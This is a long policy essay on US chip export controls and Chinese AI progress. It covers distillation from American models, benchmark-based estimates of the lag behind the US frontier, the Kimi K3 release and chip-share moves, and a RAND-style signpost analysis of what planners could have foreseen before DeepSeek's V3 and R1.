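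How much distillation has helped Chinese developers is still disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data, according to NDTV. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* called the size of the benefit the core question, and noted that prominent early research on reasoning had openly built on Google's Gemini. The view that distillation played a smaller role is easier to defend for V3 and R1, but the official's view is at least plausible for the models of 2026, given the millions of exchanges in a fortnight.

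Distillation alone is also unlikely to produce a student model much better than its teacher, and it cannot begin until the teacher is available. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Reliance on distillation could explain why Chinese models follow American ones by some months, but so could several other factors, including having fewer chips.

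### What it means for secrecy and for chip controls

If DeepSeek copied, the assumption that key methods stay inside American companies fails. OpenAI kept o1's weights, training data and full reasoning secret, but selling access to the model meant providing answers that others could use to train their own. The January 2025 rule on closed model weights does not prevent this, because distillation doesn't require access to the weights. Companies can help prevent it by checking who their customers are, watching for suspicious patterns of use and revealing less of the model's reasoning. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* puts the rate at which Anthropic's new system wrongly flags legitimate use below 0.1 percent, so these defences may not disrupt honest customers much.

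Rediscovery undermines the assumption more than distillation does, because checks on customers can't prevent it. R1-Zero and the Hong Kong experiment suggest that OpenAI's most valuable method stopped being exclusive a few months after OpenAI announced that it existed. On the evidence for R1, better account security is less likely to restore the American lead than someone who blames distillation for all of R1 would expect.

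People have drawn opposite conclusions about chip controls from the claim that DeepSeek distilled American models. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for controls. It says that people wrongly took the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories as proof that controls do not work, when much of that progress came from American models, and that distilling at scale itself requires advanced chips.

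The argument about misread progress is fair. If DeepSeek owed part of its success to OpenAI, V3 and R1 are weaker evidence of what a Chinese company can do on restricted hardware. The argument that distillation needs chips is weaker as it stands. Suppose that each of DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July 2026 contained 10,000 tokens, a generous guess for an average, for a total of 121 billion. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the company's cluster of 2,048 H800s needed 3.7 days to train on a trillion tokens. The same cluster could therefore train a model of V3's size on all the exchanges in about eleven hours. Using Claude's problems and grades for reinforcement learning would take longer, because the student model has to generate many attempts of its own. Chips matter mostly earlier, because a student needs a strong base model before a teacher's examples help much, and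 training that base takes weeks on thousands of chips.

The opposite conclusion is that chip controls target the wrong thing, because a company can buy the results of American computing power without buying the chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. According to Just Security, Brookings has observed that distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come near American performance with far less compute. If so, withholding chips hinders China less than the planners supposed, as long as it can query American models.

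The two sides can accept the same facts and still disagree about whether chips or teacher models are scarcer for Chinese companies. If the companies already have enough chips to build good base models, access to a teacher is the limit, and closing it off would hurt them more than another chip rule. If they are short of chips even for that, a teacher is a supplement and the chip rules constrain them more. Anthropic's October figures allow a rough test. A developer that depended on Claude's reasoning, and lost 90 percent or more of it without finding another teacher, should release its next model late or fall further behind.

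## Which reading predicted what Chinese developers did next?

Each of the four readings implied a forecast for 2025 and 2026, although hardly anyone wrote one down at the time. If the controls had failed, the time Chinese models took to match American ones on the same tests (the lag) should have shrunk whatever Washington did. If the controls were needed and took time to work, the lag should have held steady or grown as American companies built larger clusters. Investors who sold Nvidia on 27 January 2025 reasoned that cheaper AI needs fewer chips; if so, chip sales should have fallen. If copying explained DeepSeek's success, Chinese progress should have slowed once American companies cut off access to their models' outputs.

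Some of these forecasts were easier to satisfy than others. A supporter of the controls could claim success whether the Chinese lag held steady or grew. But the lag could also hold steady if the controls did nothing and Chinese companies kept pace by learning from American work, so only a growing lag would give the necessity reading much support.

January 2025 is also a poor baseline for measuring the lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found that open-weight models were closest to the closed frontier around the time of R1, which reached several score levels 4.3 months after o1-preview had. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14, according to Epoch AI. R1's lag was therefore close to the shortest China had managed. The lag could be expected to lengthen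 afterwards regardless of chip supply, because exceptional results are usually followed by more ordinary ones, so a return to six or seven months is weak evidence about export controls.

### DeepSeek after R1

The main official evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. These are some of the scores CAISI reported that December, in percent.

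| Test | R1 (Jan. 2025) | R1-0528 (May 2025) | V3.1 (Aug. 2025) | GPT-5 (Aug. 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 63.0 |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| GPQA (doctoral-level science) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 |

DeepSeek's score for software repair more than doubled in seven months. GPT-5, released two weeks before V3.1, still scored higher on every test listed, by a wide margin in hacking. CAISI's software repair score for R1 is about half the 49.2 that DeepSeek had reported, probably because the result depends heavily on the program a model uses to edit and run code, so scores from different testers are hard to compare.

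CAISI's September evaluation also found that one of the American models performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35 percent less on average. In January, o1 had cost 27 times as much as R1, so American companies seem to have closed the price gap within eight months, at least with their smaller models. Patel and colleagues had predicted such quick imitation.

DeepSeek made its gains in 2025 with little additional training compute. Epoch AI estimates that V3.2, the last release of the year, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about a quarter more than V3. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, V3 scores 133 and V3.2 scores 146. Much of that rise came from adding written reasoning. With plenty of chips, DeepSeek would probably have trained a larger model in the meantime, though it might have waited anyway because it was still getting good results from the old one.

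DeepSeek released V3 seven or eight months after V2, but took sixteen months to follow it with a preview of V4, on 24 April 2026. Release dates alone don't show whether DeepSeek was behind schedule. CAISI (2026) called V4 Pro, the larger version, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek very probably used Blackwell chips for V4, so it probably lagged by that much even with better hardware than US export rules were meant to allow.

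CAISI belongs to the department that writes the chip rules, so it has some reason to welcome evidence that China is behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested a political agenda and pointed out that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant one. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and other groups have estimated similar lags using different methods.

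### Why estimates of the lag differ

Two of those groups published results in mid-2026. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models, which were largely Chinese, with the best closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skill. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, it gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks. A smaller exercise, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), used Artificial Analysis's scores.

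| Estimate | Models compared | Lag in months | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro and the American frontier, in five fields | 8 | Growing |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and best closed models | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule | Up from an average of 3 in 2023–2025 |
| *How far behind are open models*, unpublished tests | Best open and best closed models | 8–10 | Growing since R1 |
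| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | Best open and best closed models | 4–6 | Growing since R1 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and closed models | 3.4 | Roughly steady on the same index, by The Decoder's account |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro against closed models, hacking only | 4–7 | Down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks it was level with GPT-5, then eight months old. V4 Pro nearly matched the new GPT-5.5 in published mathematics competitions, scoring 97 percent against 100 on OTIS-AIME 2025. It did far worse on two tests with unpublished questions, scoring 46 percent against 79 on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 44 against 78 on PortBench,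 which tests how well a model rewrites programs in another programming language. Developers can train towards a published test, deliberately or by leaving its questions in the training data. The LessWrong analysis suggests that Chinese and other open developers do so more than the closed laboratories.

Unpublished tests, by contrast, can understate the abilities of Chinese models. Testers often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions from leaking to the developer, and those companies sometimes run a model slightly less well than its maker would. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro itself on cloud chips and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's own results.

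The definition of "matching" matters nearly as much. New models arrive every few weeks or months, and two rarely have exactly the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that a Chinese model's lag can be measured from the nearest American model above it, from the nearest below it, or between smooth lines drawn through both groups. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. It came out 8.4 months after GPT-5 and 5.1 months after Gemini 3 Pro, so the choice between them changes its measured lag by 3.3 months.

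Epoch AI's data can support the claim that open models lag closed ones by four months, six months or more than eight, depending on the measure. Epoch AI reruns its index many times on random resamples of the test results and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the reruns. This generous rule gives a lag of four months. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright gives six. Epoch AI also reports an average gap of 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

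CAISI draws lines instead, using a method that psychologists developed for school examinations. It gives each model a capability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

It then finds the values that best fit all the results and compares the trend of the leading American models with that of the leading Chinese ones. On the scale CAISI uses for publication, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, released one day before V4 Pro, scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were therefore about

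3^(460 / 200) ≈ 12.5

times as good. An eight-month lag sounds small, but American models had improved a great deal in those eight months. If the frontier speeds up, the gap in ability grows even when the lag in months does not.

All of these estimates miss some gaps that are still open. A lag can be measured only from a level the follower has reached, so a sudden American advance does not lengthen it until months pass without a match. AISI said that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded. It warned that its July figures did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. American companies also keep some of their best models private.

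Because the methods differ so much, it is safest to compare each estimate with its own earlier values. The broad estimates show a lag that either held steady or grew by a few months after R1. Only AISI found a clear reduction, and only for hacking. These results are poor support for the prediction that the lag would shrink, and modest support for the claim that controls would lengthen it, given how short the lag had been in January 2025. Nobody can observe what the lag would have been without the controls. If Chinese companies could have bought any chip they liked, they might have drawn level by 2026, and a steady lag would then be a success for the controls.

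### Fewer chips, but not very late

The lag is surprisingly short for companies with so much less compute. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate it labels speculative, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as much. If methods improve threefold a year and both companies learn of them at the same time, the one with less compute should need

ln 11.4 / ln 3 ≈ 2.2 years

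to reach GPT-5's level. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the index against GPT-5's 150.0, well within the margins of error, and it came out less than six months later.

Several things could explain the difference. The estimate for GPT-5 may be far too high, or OpenAI may have used its compute wastefully. Kimi K2.5 may be weaker in practice than its test scores suggest. Moonshot may have learned from the outputs of American models, as Anthropic alleges, or developed better methods of its own. I would not put much weight on the exact figure of 2.2 years, but the result counts against any version of the necessity reading in which model quality follows the number of chips. A lead in compute seems to protect a company from imitators for months rather than the years implied by the calculation.

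### Kimi K3

In July 2026 Washington and Silicon Valley had an argument similar to the one over R1. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had gone straight into the top tier, after American officials had taken comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the lead really had disappeared, that would have been the strongest evidence so far for the failure reading.

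K3 trailed the best American models on harder tests. It came first in a web design contest where people vote for the result they prefer, but solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in the mathematics test FrontierMath, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Some American models were close to 90 percent. The British and American institutes jointly tested K3's hacking skills, with the American models' safeguards switched off. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never took full control of its target in 41 tasks built on real flaws in the Chrome browser, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

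The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that K3 was about six months behind overall, and at least four. He noted that its score on Epoch AI's index, by a preliminary and unofficial calculation, fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. K3 also had 2.8 trillion parameters, and a model that large should have been good. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*, Moonshot credited part of the gain to a design that turned compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure. By September K3 had dropped to ninth place, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

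K3's uneven results may be a sign of distillation, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, gives a reason why copying should work worse on long tasks. A student model learns from the situations its teacher got into, but when it makes a mistake it ends up in a situation the teacher never showed it. If the chance of departing from the teacher's path is ε at each step, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is

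1 − (1 − ε)^T

A model that makes an error on 1 percent of steps has a 39 percent chance of at least one error after 50 steps and an 87 percent chance after 200. Trial-and-error training teaches a model to recover from its own mistakes, which pure imitation does not. AISI's results for other Chinese models fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on long ones. But long tasks also require a lot of trial-and-error training, so a shortage of chips would produce the same pattern. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using Claude's outputs for K3.

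### What investors expected and what happened to chip sales

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared how share prices moved around the two releases. Each figure is the change from the closing price on the first day of the period to the closing price on the last.

| | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
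| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | Not listed | −35.1% |

The American market fell by almost the same amount after R1 and K3, but different companies took the losses. After R1, chipmakers suffered because investors had heard that a leading model cost very little to train. K3 came with no such claim. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and running the Artificial Analysis test suite cost 29 percent less with K3 than with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much smaller discount than R1's. Investors seem to have treated K3 mainly as a new competitor for other Chinese laboratories, especially those that sell little besides models.

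The comparison can't show that investors had learned from 2025 that cheap Chinese models don't hurt Nvidia, because K3 wasn't cheap. Taboga also warns that both periods coincided with an earnings season, and that July 2026 brought a general fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. He makes no claim about how much of any movement the models caused.

Sales are better evidence about demand for chips. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Investors who expected cheaper AI to shrink the market for chips were wrong, at least over that period. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many different models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Taboga attributes the growth in chip sales to Jevons paradox,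 in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. That may be right, though companies might have bought just as many chips without any gain in efficiency.

In the same figures, the share of OpenRouter's traffic handled by the closed models of four American companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, fell from 64 percent in January 2025 to 23 percent in July 2026, although their volume grew nearly fortyfold. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who can switch models easily, so the shift is probably smaller elsewhere. The decline still fits the more moderate efficiency reading, that big budgets protect the leaders less than they used to.

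Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted K3 and stopped taking new subscriptions within days, much as DeepSeek had after R1. Both cases fit Ball's view that the controls mainly limit how many people Chinese companies can serve. Open weights weaken this effect, because an American hosting company can run a Chinese model on chips that no rule restricts.

### The reported delays of November 2026

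On 26 November 2026 Reuters published the first detailed account of Chinese developers blaming American measures for delays. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Business Times' version of the story, cites two people familiar with the matter who said Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One of them said the delay was partly due to safeguards against distillation, and that a new American rule on renting chips abroad could push the launch into early 2027 or later. People familiar with Moonshot said its usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

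This appears to support the distillation reading, coming about six weeks after Anthropic announced its new defences, but the delay was very short when the story appeared. It was still November, and the same source said Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year. AI companies often miss launch dates. Three days earlier Zhipu had released GLM-5.4, which it says performs like models three or four times its size, so the company was still making progress.

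The explanation for the delay comes from one anonymous person, who said only that the safeguards were part of the cause. Insiders at Zhipu, a listed company, have some reason not to invent bad news. They also have a reason to blame Washington or Anthropic for a late model, because that is less embarrassing than admitting a failed training run. The rule on overseas chips took effect on 19 November, too late to explain much of a delay that month, so if American action did cause the delay, the safeguards are the likelier cause. This testimony makes the distillation reading only somewhat more probable. A second late model from another company would strengthen that reading considerably more.

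Alibaba would be a better test of the predicted slowdown than Zhipu. By Anthropic's counts, Alibaba collected exchanges with Claude at about eight times Zhipu's daily rate, so losing access should hurt it more. Developers may also have switched to distilling another model. The Information's unverified report that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to GPT-6 Astra appeared after Anthropic introduced its new defences. As long as one leading American model remains open to distillation, the prediction has not had a fair test.

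The forecast about Moonshot assumes a total loss of access to foreign compute, which had not happened. "Major release" is also a flexible term, since Kimi K2 came out in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026, already a year apart. Still, if development time rises in proportion as compute falls, a company whose schedule would double must be getting about half its compute from abroad. The controls, then, had left Moonshot with a great deal of foreign compute, and losing it would hurt the company. The lags measured up to autumn 2026 reflect that access, so they can't show what tighter rules would do.

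Other late-2026 figures are mixed. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model was only 3 percent behind on LiveBench, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported a gap of 28 percent on the Artificial Analysis index, where the best Chinese model scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Fable 5.2 was new, and Artificial Analysis had recently made changes to its tests that slightly hurt Chinese models. Tom's Hardware also cited a report that DeepSeek was struggling with the new safeguards as well. It thought the lag might grow to nine months, which only models released in 2027 can confirm.

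| Reading | What it implied for 2025–2026 | What happened by late November 2026 | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls failed | The lag shrinks despite the rules | Mostly wrong: broad tests show a steady or slightly longer lag, though it shrank for hacking | Whether China would have caught up with free access to chips |
| Controls are needed | The lag persists or grows | Right about persistence, which was the easy part; growth is small and uncertain | Whether chips caused the lag, and whether it grows once overseas computing is harder to get |
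| AI became cheaper, as investors understood it | Demand for chips falls | Wrong: Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose 86 percent in a year | Whether efficiency caused the extra demand; how much protection large budgets still give |
| American models were copied | Progress slows once access to outputs ends | Too early: one flagship model is weeks late, and one source partly blames the safeguards | Whether delays spread to other companies, and whether they last if no other teacher is available |

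## What would a well-chosen set of signposts have predicted?

Hardly anyone wrote down what they expected from Chinese AI developers before V3 and R1 came out, so afterwards almost everyone could claim to have been roughly right. Strategic planners can prevent this by listing the assumptions behind a strategy, picking an observable quantity to watch for each one (a signpost), and deciding in advance which value will make them review the strategy (a trigger). One can build such a list for the American strategy now and check it against what was public in December 2024 and January 2025, although whoever builds it already knows what happened.

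### How planners use signposts

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which was trying to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends. That works badly when trends break, as they did at the end of the Cold War. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts instead from the plan an organisation already has. Planners list the assertions about the future that the plan rests on, keep the ones whose failure would significantly change it, and ask how each could plausibly fail within the planning period. For every vulnerable assumption, they define actions that might influence whether it fails, preparations in case it does, and signposts. Organisations rarely write their assumptions down, so finding them is much of the work. A later RAND book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions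 that leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

Dewar and colleagues define a signpost as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". In one of their examples, Shell was considering an expensive platform to extract gas from the Troll field. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay where they had been for nearly ten years. But European countries had an informal agreement to limit the Soviet Union to 35 percent of their oil and gas markets. If relations thawed, they might drop the limit, and cheap Soviet gas would push prices down. So Shell needed to watch politics in Moscow, because by the time the gas price moved, it might already have built the platform.

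*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) separates the signpost from the trigger more clearly. Its case study is planning for floods and water shortages in the Rhine delta when nobody knows how fast the climate will change. A signpost is the information to track, and a trigger is the critical value at which planners take an action they have already specified. Without an agreed action, people would still have to argue about what to do when the trigger was reached. The action may defend the plan without changing it, correct it, take advantage of an opportunity or start a full reassessment. For the chip controls, officials might lower the performance limit for exports as a correction, or consider whether any such limit can hold as part of a reassessment.

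### What makes a good signpost

A signpost has to be tied to a particular assumption, so that planners know what to reconsider when the signpost changes. DeepSeek's place in Apple's app rankings, which drew enormous attention in January 2025, was a poor signpost because no part of American strategy depended on it.

A signpost also has to move early enough for policymakers to act on it. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, set the deadline for a signal by taking the date when a policy stops meeting its goals and subtracting the time needed to prepare the next step. The Commerce Department took about ten months to close the H800 gap after people inside the government noticed it. A signal two months before R1 would therefore have been early enough to brief the president, but much too late to change which chips DeepSeek had.

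Signposts near the cause of a change usually change before those near its effects. In the Dutch flood programme that Haasnoot and colleagues studied, sea level can give an earlier and clearer signal than flood damage, which also depends on many other things. But officials tend to find damage more convincing because they are responsible for preventing it. For AI, efficiency trends and the performance of legal chips are near the cause, while test scores and prices are near the effect.

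A good signpost should also be more likely to appear if one claim is true than if its rivals are. Pherson Associates' *IALEIA Webinar Indicators Presentation* (2012), training material for intelligence analysts, calls indicators "diagnostic" when they help distinguish between hypotheses. Such indicators have a likelihood ratio far from 1. Many striking events fail this test. Dewar and colleagues imagine the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman. One UN intervention would not establish such a shift, and even interventions in all of the next seven conflicts would leave some doubt. The planner has to judge how many instances are enough and weigh them against instances that point the other way.

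Signposts are also more useful if they are hard to fake or reinterpret. Dewar and colleagues give the example of a bank robber waving an unloaded gun. DeepSeek's own test scores raise a similar suspicion, but anyone can repeat the tests using published weights. Observers can cheat too, by deciding afterwards that six months was never the limit that mattered, so they should write down the trigger beforehand. Someone has to monitor the signposts, a job the Dutch programme gave to a group of ten experts on climate, water and the economy.

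### A set built from the five assumptions

The table applies these tests to Washington's assumptions about compute, the controls, the American lead, secret methods and spending. The controls have three signposts because they can fail in several ways.

| Signpost | Assumption it tests | Trigger | What the trigger starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag: time for a Chinese model to match a leading American one on shared tests | The American lead is long | Under six months, on at least two tests | A new estimate of the lead |
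| Method: time for a Chinese company to reproduce a new American method | Key methods stay inside American companies | Under six months | A review of how much secrecy can protect |
| Efficiency: yearly fall in the compute needed for the same performance | Frontier performance needs very large compute | More than 2.15-fold | A shorter estimate of how long a compute lead lasts |
| Price: lowest price for a given level of performance | Spending protects the leaders | A tenth of the leader's price within a year | A review of what large budgets buy |
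| Legal chips: computing power of the best chip still legal to sell to China | Controls deny China compute | More than half that of the barred chip it replaces | A lower export limit |
| Training compute behind the best Chinese model | Controls deny China compute | More than a third of the largest American run with published figures | An inquiry into where the chips came from |
| Chinese output of AI chips | Controls deny China compute | The equivalent of 100,000 H100s a year | A review of the rules on chipmaking equipment |

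These triggers are judgements, and a different planner would choose different ones. The six-month limit is half the year or more by which a LessWrong contributor had thought Chinese companies trailed. The efficiency trigger comes from the formula for how long a compute advantage lasts. If methods improve 2.15-fold a year, a tenfold advantage lasts

ln 10 / ln 2.15 ≈ 3.0 years

and any faster rate shortens it. Three years seems a reasonable minimum for a policy that takes a year to revise and several more to have its full effect.

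### What the signposts showed before V3 and R1

The next table shows the readings a planner could have taken from public information on two dates. The first column uses information available before 26 December 2024 but excludes everything about V3, including the weights, which DeepSeek had put online without documentation on 25 December. The second uses information available before R1's release on 20 January 2025. A reading is a hit if it reached its trigger and pointed towards what DeepSeek then released, and a silence if it did not reach its trigger. "Not scored" marks cells that only later documents could fill.

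| Signpost | Before V3 | Before R1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | A little over two months in mathematics (the R1 preview against o1-preview) | The same, plus V3 close to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hit, and partly a false alarm |
| Method | A little over two months | The same | Hit |
| Efficiency | 1.68-fold (estimate from 2020) or about 2.7-fold (from 2024) | The same | Hit on the newer estimate only |
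| Price | A price war in China and reports of low costs | V3 at about an eleventh of Claude's price for input and a fourteenth for output | Weak signal, then hit |
| Legal chips | 100 percent until October 2023, then about 15 percent | The same | Early hit, then a misleading silence |
| Training compute | Not scored | V3 at 9 percent of Llama 3.1 405B | Silence |
| Chinese chip output | Not scored | Not scored | None |

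The most informative evidence before V3 was the R1 preview of 20 November. It reached two triggers at once, but only by DeepSeek's own account, in one subject and without published weights. But on 20 December OpenAI showed results from o3 that put the Americans ahead again. A cautious planner would have concluded that a Chinese company could follow a new American method within months, and that American companies might have a better model by then.

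DeepSeek's low costs had also drawn attention well before the winter. V2 set off a price war among Chinese AI companies in the spring of 2024, and an opinion article in Institutional Investor collects some of the comments that followed. Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg wrote that a DeepSeek programming model had impressed much of the global technology community, and that its developers claimed to have beaten competitors at a fraction of the cost despite the restrictions on chips. Andrew Carr, chief scientist at an American animation start-up, told the Financial Times that DeepSeek's unusual design let it perform about as well as Llama 3 and GPT-4 for less money. These comments are listed in the table as a weak signal because they include no price ratio. A planner who accepted Carr's comparison with GPT-4 and looked up the prices might well have concluded that summer that this signpost had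 passed its trigger.

The efficiency signpost would have led to the right kind of forecast but the wrong number. Suppose someone had tried to estimate, just before V3, what it would cost to train a model as good as Llama 3.1 405B. Llama had come out five months earlier and taken 30.8 million chip-hours. At a yearly gain of 2.7, the estimate would have been

30.8 million / 2.7^(5/12) ≈ 20 million chip-hours

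or about $41 million at $2 an hour. V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours and cost $5.6 million, about a seventh as much. General trends could not supply the missing factor, but the paper on V2 contained a good part of it, since V2 already used the sparse design behind most of V3's saving over Llama. A planner would have needed an engineer to explain why that mattered.

The legal-chip signpost is the most instructive failure in the set. It had passed its trigger by late 2022, when Nvidia began selling China the A800, which had the same computing power as the barred A100. By December 2024, the best chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, the H20, had only about 15 percent of the H100's computing power, so the signpost showed no problem. But DeepSeek still had its H800s and High-Flyer its A100s, which kept working after rules barred their sale. A planner would have done better to watch how much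 computing power Chinese companies already owned. That is much harder to measure, which is probably why watching sales limits is tempting.

V3's release made a cheap reasoning model the obvious next product. On the day V3 came out, Willison quoted a passage from its documentation in which DeepSeek described transferring reasoning ability to V3 from "the DeepSeek-R1 series of models". Anyone who read his post knew 25 days before R1's release that R1 existed and was good enough to help train another model. V3's low prices suggested that R1 would be cheap too.

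Before V3, the signposts would have supported a forecast that a cheap Chinese model near the frontier was likely within months, and by the eve of R1 they would have supported a more confident one. They would not have predicted the fall in Nvidia's shares. Most of the readings had been public for at least a month when the shares fell, and investors had not reacted to them. Forecasting the fall would have required knowing when investors would start paying attention, which none of the seven signposts measures.

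The set also would not have shown whether export controls work. V3's training run used 9 percent of Llama's compute, which could mean that chip shortages forced DeepSeek to economise or that DeepSeek found a better design and didn't need more. A single reading of the training-compute signpost can't distinguish between these explanations. The price of barred chips inside China would have been a better signpost of whether the controls work.

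The lag reading correctly pointed to R1 in the short term, but it could still mislead. R1's lag turned out to be close to the shortest on record, and broad tests later put Chinese models several months further behind. Anyone who took the trigger as proof that the American lead had vanished would have been wrong. A trigger should start a review, and in this case reviewers should have checked whether a two-month lag was typical.

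### The hindsight problem

Someone who knows that DeepSeek released a low-cost reasoning model will naturally choose signposts about cost and reasoning. Hindsight may also have shaped the choice of triggers and sources. The Bloomberg and Financial Times comments date from mid-2024, but *Institutional Investor* selected them after R1's release, from all of that year's reporting on Chinese AI.

The triggers are the easiest part to check, because one can change them and compare the results. A lag trigger of three months or a year would have given the same result as six months. Any limit on legal chips would have caught the A800 and H800, which had the full computing power of the chips they replaced. The price and efficiency results are less robust. V3 narrowly meets a tenfold price trigger, and at its regular rates it would miss a fifteenfold one. The efficiency signpost is triggered only on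 the 2024 estimate. On the 2020 estimate, a tenfold compute lead lasts 4.4 years, so the signpost would not be triggered.

One way to check the choice of signposts is to drop some and see whether the forecast still holds. The "near the frontier within months" part needs either the lag signpost or the method signpost, and the "cheap" part needs either efficiency or price. Of the 21 ways to drop two of the seven signposts, only two remove both signposts for the same part.

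| Two signposts dropped | Forecast before V3 | Forecast before R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag and method | Cheaper Chinese models, with no date or level | The same, though R1 is known to exist |
| Efficiency and price | Near the frontier within months, cost unknown | The same |
| Efficiency and any other except price | Near the frontier within months, cost uncertain | Unchanged |
| Any other pair | Unchanged | Unchanged |

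Before V3, removing two signposts at once spoils part of the forecast for seven of the 21 possible pairs. One is lag and method. The other six pair efficiency with another signpost, and removing any of these loses only the evidence on cost, leaving the date and level intact. Before R1, when the price signpost has also reached its trigger, only two pairs matter. The forecast is therefore fairly robust by January, but in December it depends heavily on the R1 preview, which supplies both the lag and method readings. If DeepSeek had not released the preview, neither signpost would have had a reading until V3, and the best public evidence would have been Carr's remark about matching GPT-4, a model then more than a year old.

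It is fairer to drop the signposts that nobody would have thought of in time. Dewar and colleagues used an exercise to stop experts from extending current trends. They told 16 people at RAND, nearly half of them serving officers, to imagine that they had slept for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army was now for. The questions showed what the experts thought mattered, even though nobody knew the answers.

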